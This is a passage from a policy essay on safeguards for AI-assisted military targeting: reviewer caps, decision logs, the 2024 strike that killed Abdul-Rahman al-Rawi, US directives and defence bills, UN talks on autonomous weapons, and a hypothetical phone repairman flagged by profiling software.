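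The officer should also have to write down why he thinks the person is a lawful target, in enough detail that evidence could prove him wrong. "He carried mortar rounds into the house on 3 May" would meet this standard, but "his pattern of life is consistent with membership" would not. Officers could evade the rule by using stock phrases or having a language model write a plausible reason for every name. Inspectors could catch copied reasons by comparing files, since many people are unlikely to have done exactly the same thing. To catch the others, they would have to check each reason against the evidence.

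Having the officer write his first assessment before seeing the score might help. It would not eliminate automation bias, since the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments also answered first and still usually deferred to the machine. But an officer with real evidence might keep to his own assessment more often than they did.

A daily cap on the number of names each reviewer may approve works better than a minimum review time. A minimum time is easy to write into a procedure, but an officer can fake it by leaving a file open while he does something else. Under a cap, he gains nothing by hurrying. With a cap of two names a day, 300 reviewers would need 43 days to get through the 25,800 names in the worked example.

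Current practice in finding targets of all kinds seems to be moving the other way. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the American agency that analyses satellite images, as saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also claimed that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people reviewed 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Whitworth may not have meant the two figures to be combined, and the decisions included dismissing targets as well as choosing them.

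A commander could get around a cap by assigning untrained soldiers as reviewers. He could also reclassify the target as a building, so that the man who lives there isn't counted toward the cap. The cap would have to apply whenever a person is the reason for the attack.

None of these rules shows whether reviewers would notice a bad case. An army could find out by adding the files of known civilians to the queue, counting how many the officers rejected, and withdrawing the files before anyone could act on an approval. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real luggage. If officers approved most of the planted files, nobody could claim that their approval protected civilians.

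### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres from a parked car in Iraq when a strike hit the car and killed him. His brother Anmar identified the remains.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon eventually accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. Airwars thinks this may be the first time any military has admitted killing a civilian in a strike assisted by AI.

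But the military would not confirm that AI had played any part. A spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If the second statement is true, the first is weak evidence that AI was not used, because investigators who cannot tell which strikes used AI would find no indication of it either way. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

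Al-Rawi's death does not appear to have been a proxy killing. His brother says the strike hit the car, and nothing suggests that anyone had selected al-Rawi himself. But the missing record would matter just as much if software had put him on a list. Without such a record, investigators cannot tell whether the mistake came from the software, the data or an officer, and nobody can calculate how often the software is wrong. Logs therefore have to come before the other safeguards that act after a strike.

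A useful log would record the version of the software, the person's score, the threshold that day and the data behind the score. It would also show which evidence the officer opened, what reason he gave, and which names he refused. The command could still evade the log by settling cases over the telephone. It could also delete entries later, so an inspector outside the command should hold a copy that nobody can alter.

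The technical obstacles seem modest. Whitworth said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The difficulty is keeping the disclosure attached when staff copy a finding into another report. The Post found that Israeli commanders lost track of AI's role at that step. The Pentagon's September rules also require software teams to keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets" that they used, so the department already considers this kind of record practical.

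Logs show why the army attacked someone, but investigators still have to establish who he was. They should investigate a random sample of strikes as well as those that provoke complaints, because a strike that leaves no witnesses may produce no complaint. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Joint Staff spokesperson as saying that a key update in the April 2026 targeting manual was greater attention to mitigating civilian harm. But Hegseth had cut the teams that did this work by about 90 per cent. Commanders will find it hard to follow better guidance if too few people are left to map the civilians around a target or examine the site afterwards.

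Al-Rawi's family received a letter dated 29 January 2025, signed by the then chief of staff of the US Air Force. It offered condolences but did not explain the circumstances of the strike or mention any process for holding anyone accountable. His brother says the American military paid them nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing their house.

Human Rights Watch wants states to give victims of military AI accessible ways to obtain redress. In a case of proxy killing, the outcome would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. The repairman's family would have trouble showing that he never belonged to the armed group, just as engineers have trouble finding confirmed civilians for their tests. A fair procedure would therefore require the army to produce its independent evidence, and would compensate the family if there was none.

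An army that investigated properly could also publish its error rates. It could make them look lower by counting every unidentified man as a fighter, so it should report confirmed fighters, confirmed civilians and unidentified people separately. A large number of unidentified people would show that the army often could not establish whom it had killed.

### Washington's rules and the gap in them

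The Pentagon's main policy on machines and lethal force is Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. It requires autonomous weapon systems to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive also sets up a review process for such weapons.

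The directive would do little to protect the phone repairman, because no machine both selects and attacks him. The software that proposes his name falls outside a policy written for weapons, although it may have more influence on his death than the missile's guidance system. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. But even an agreed definition would leave this gap unless the policy also covered software that nominates people for attack.

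The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the press does not appear to have reported a new version by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting manual in April.

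According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than an external regulator, accountable for the use of AI, which leaves enforcement to the armed forces. It also requires agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. A supplier that refused to let the Pentagon use its model for profiling could therefore lose its contract.

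The Pentagon could still use its contracts to require that targeting software display the age of every record, separate predictions from human reports, and keep a log that inspectors can read. Its September rules already require approved AI coding services to let officials audit and monitor their use.

Congress could make some of this compulsory. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Covered systems would have to "maintain records of target selection data and logic" and let operators intervene. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Republican majority accepted this text, which largely follows a Democratic bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

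Records kept under the record-keeping clause could have answered the al-Rawi family's question, if the clause covers software that finds targets as well as weapons. The Arms Control Association describes a framework for both autonomous weapons and military AI, but many of its requirements, such as fail-safes that restore manual control, make most sense for weapons. An army could also technically comply with the clause by saving a random forest's thousands of branching conditions, which would preserve the software's logic without giving anyone an understandable reason for its decision.

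The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme's reach would depend largely on how an incident is defined. If software correctly calculates the repairman's score as 82 and an officer has him killed, engineers could say that nothing malfunctioned and so there was no incident to report.

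Neither version is law. A Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, and Huber (2026) reported in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* on 28 November that Congress was still negotiating the final bill. Democrats are about to take control of both chambers and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may also give them some leverage. The memo that Vincent obtained directs officials to consult Congress about the command's proposed authorities by 31 December, and legislators could ask for logs and local testing in return.

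Export controls have a similar gap. The Arms Trade Treaty covers weapons such as combat aircraft, missiles and rifles, but not software that ranks people. European Union law comes closer to covering such software, because governments can require a licence to export surveillance tools that a buyer may use for serious violations of the law of war. A seller could avoid this requirement by supplying a general language model or ordinary cloud storage, neither of which is specially designed for surveillance, and the buyer could then use it to build the profile.

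### Geneva and New York

The main international talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Anews reports that a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the review conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether it should be binding.

Around 100 countries at the UN conference supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Some delegations rejected a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, and the conference agreed to "develop" one instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks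 to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that a binding treaty was "still open", according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did with cluster munitions, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

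The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. This would forbid an army from connecting a list of scored people directly to armed drones. It would not protect the repairman, because an officer approves the attack on him. It could even encourage token approvals, since an army could escape the ban by adding a person who presses a key every 20 seconds. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define what a human decision requires.

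Human Rights Watch addresses decision-support systems directly in its briefing for the informal exchanges on military AI that the UN held in Geneva in June 2026 under a separate General Assembly resolution. With the coalition Stop Killer Robots, it calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting the moratorium, states would have to meet several conditions, such as making systems explainable and traceable, limiting their speed and scale to what users can mentally handle, and ensuring that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. The June exchanges had no power to impose the moratorium or these conditions.

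The proposed moratorium is much broader than a ban on proxy killing. It could stop an army from using image recognition to find a missile launcher in an empty field, where the danger to civilians is small. An army can also evade the phrase "as the basis" by claiming that a score was only one of several inputs. The Israeli military already describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A ban on attacking any person based on a profile alone would be easier to justify to an army, and it would not apply to launchers.

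The broader ban may be easier to enforce, however, because it is easier to verify that an army has switched a system off than how far an officer relied on it. A narrow ban would be hard to police without the logs that the US military apparently lacked in al-Rawi's case.

### Speed, secrecy and rivals

Armed forces object that such rules would make them too slow. The objection is strongest for incoming missiles, which a ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down, but this does not require profiling anyone. A suspected fighter may also be in reach only briefly, for instance when his phone comes on for ten minutes after months off. The army must then locate him quickly, but it could have established weeks earlier whether he was a fighter.

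An officer who has a thousand names to approve by evening is short of time because his commanders gave him that workload. Human Rights Watch argues that an army should not be able to use time pressure it created as an excuse for skipping precautions. This seems right if the army was free to attack fewer people. It is less persuasive when the enemy sets the pace, for example by launching a surprise offensive.

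The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold information from the public than to avoid recording it. If fighters learn that changing SIM cards raises their scores, they will stop doing it, and a written reason may expose an informant. But an army can keep its logs classified and show them to inspectors and legislators with security clearance. It can also publish an error rate after a year's delay without revealing any trait in the profile. If the spokesperson in the al-Rawi case was telling the truth, the military itself did not have the missing information, so secrecy cannot excuse its absence.

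One objection to safeguards is that an army that restrains itself will lose to a rival that does not. The Pentagon's new targeting manual also cites adversaries' progress in AI. But one side's violations do not legally release the other from its duties to civilians. The practical advantage of profiling is also doubtful in a war between great powers, whose soldiers can mostly be recognised without it.

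Restraint makes guerrillas harder to fight. Suppose the army in the worked example could find independent evidence against only a quarter of the 16,000 fighters on its first list. The rule would protect the 9,800 civilians from deliberate attack, but it would also spare 12,000 fighters, some of whom would go on to kill people. The army could watch them, arrest them where it controls the ground, or attack them when they fight, but these methods are slower and put more of its soldiers at risk. A commander who rejects the rule for this reason should at least have to say how many civilians he is willing to kill to reach those fighters.

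### The phone repairman under strict rules

Under strict rules, the army in the opening case would still have the phone records, and its software might still give the repairman a score of 82. But legal reviewers would have approved the software only for finding leads, and analysts would have investigated a sample of people who scored between 80 and 85. If they found that about one in ten was a fighter, the commander could raise the threshold to 90, and then no officer would open the repairman's file.

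Suppose the score threshold stays at 80 and a phone repairman is flagged. The auditors have compared error rates by occupation, but the town has only three phone repairmen, too few to show up in the figures. The man's file goes to an officer who has one other case that day and cannot yet see the score. The officer must record what the man has done for the armed group and where the evidence comes from. He finds the calls, the new SIM cards and the nights near the group's building, all from the same telephone company. None of this tells him what the man has done for the group, so he cannot complete the form or approve an attack.

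The strike stops there, before anyone knows what the man does for a living. The officer does not have to prove that the repairman is innocent or guess that his shop explains his high score. If the officer then asks someone who knows the street, he will learn about the shop and can record the reason and close the file. The engineers can also use the case to correct the software, since they rarely have a confirmed civilian with a high score.

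The same rule protects the repairman even if he really is building bombs in his back room, and he will go on building them unless the army finds evidence about him in particular. The army can watch the shop, and if it sees him take delivery of explosives, it will have that evidence and may be able to attack lawfully.

The procedure could also lead the officer to approve an attack on an innocent man. A customer who owes the repairman money might falsely claim to have seen him carrying rockets, which would give the officer a specific reason to attack. But the log would show what the customer had claimed and who had believed it, and an investigator could go to the town and ask about the debt.
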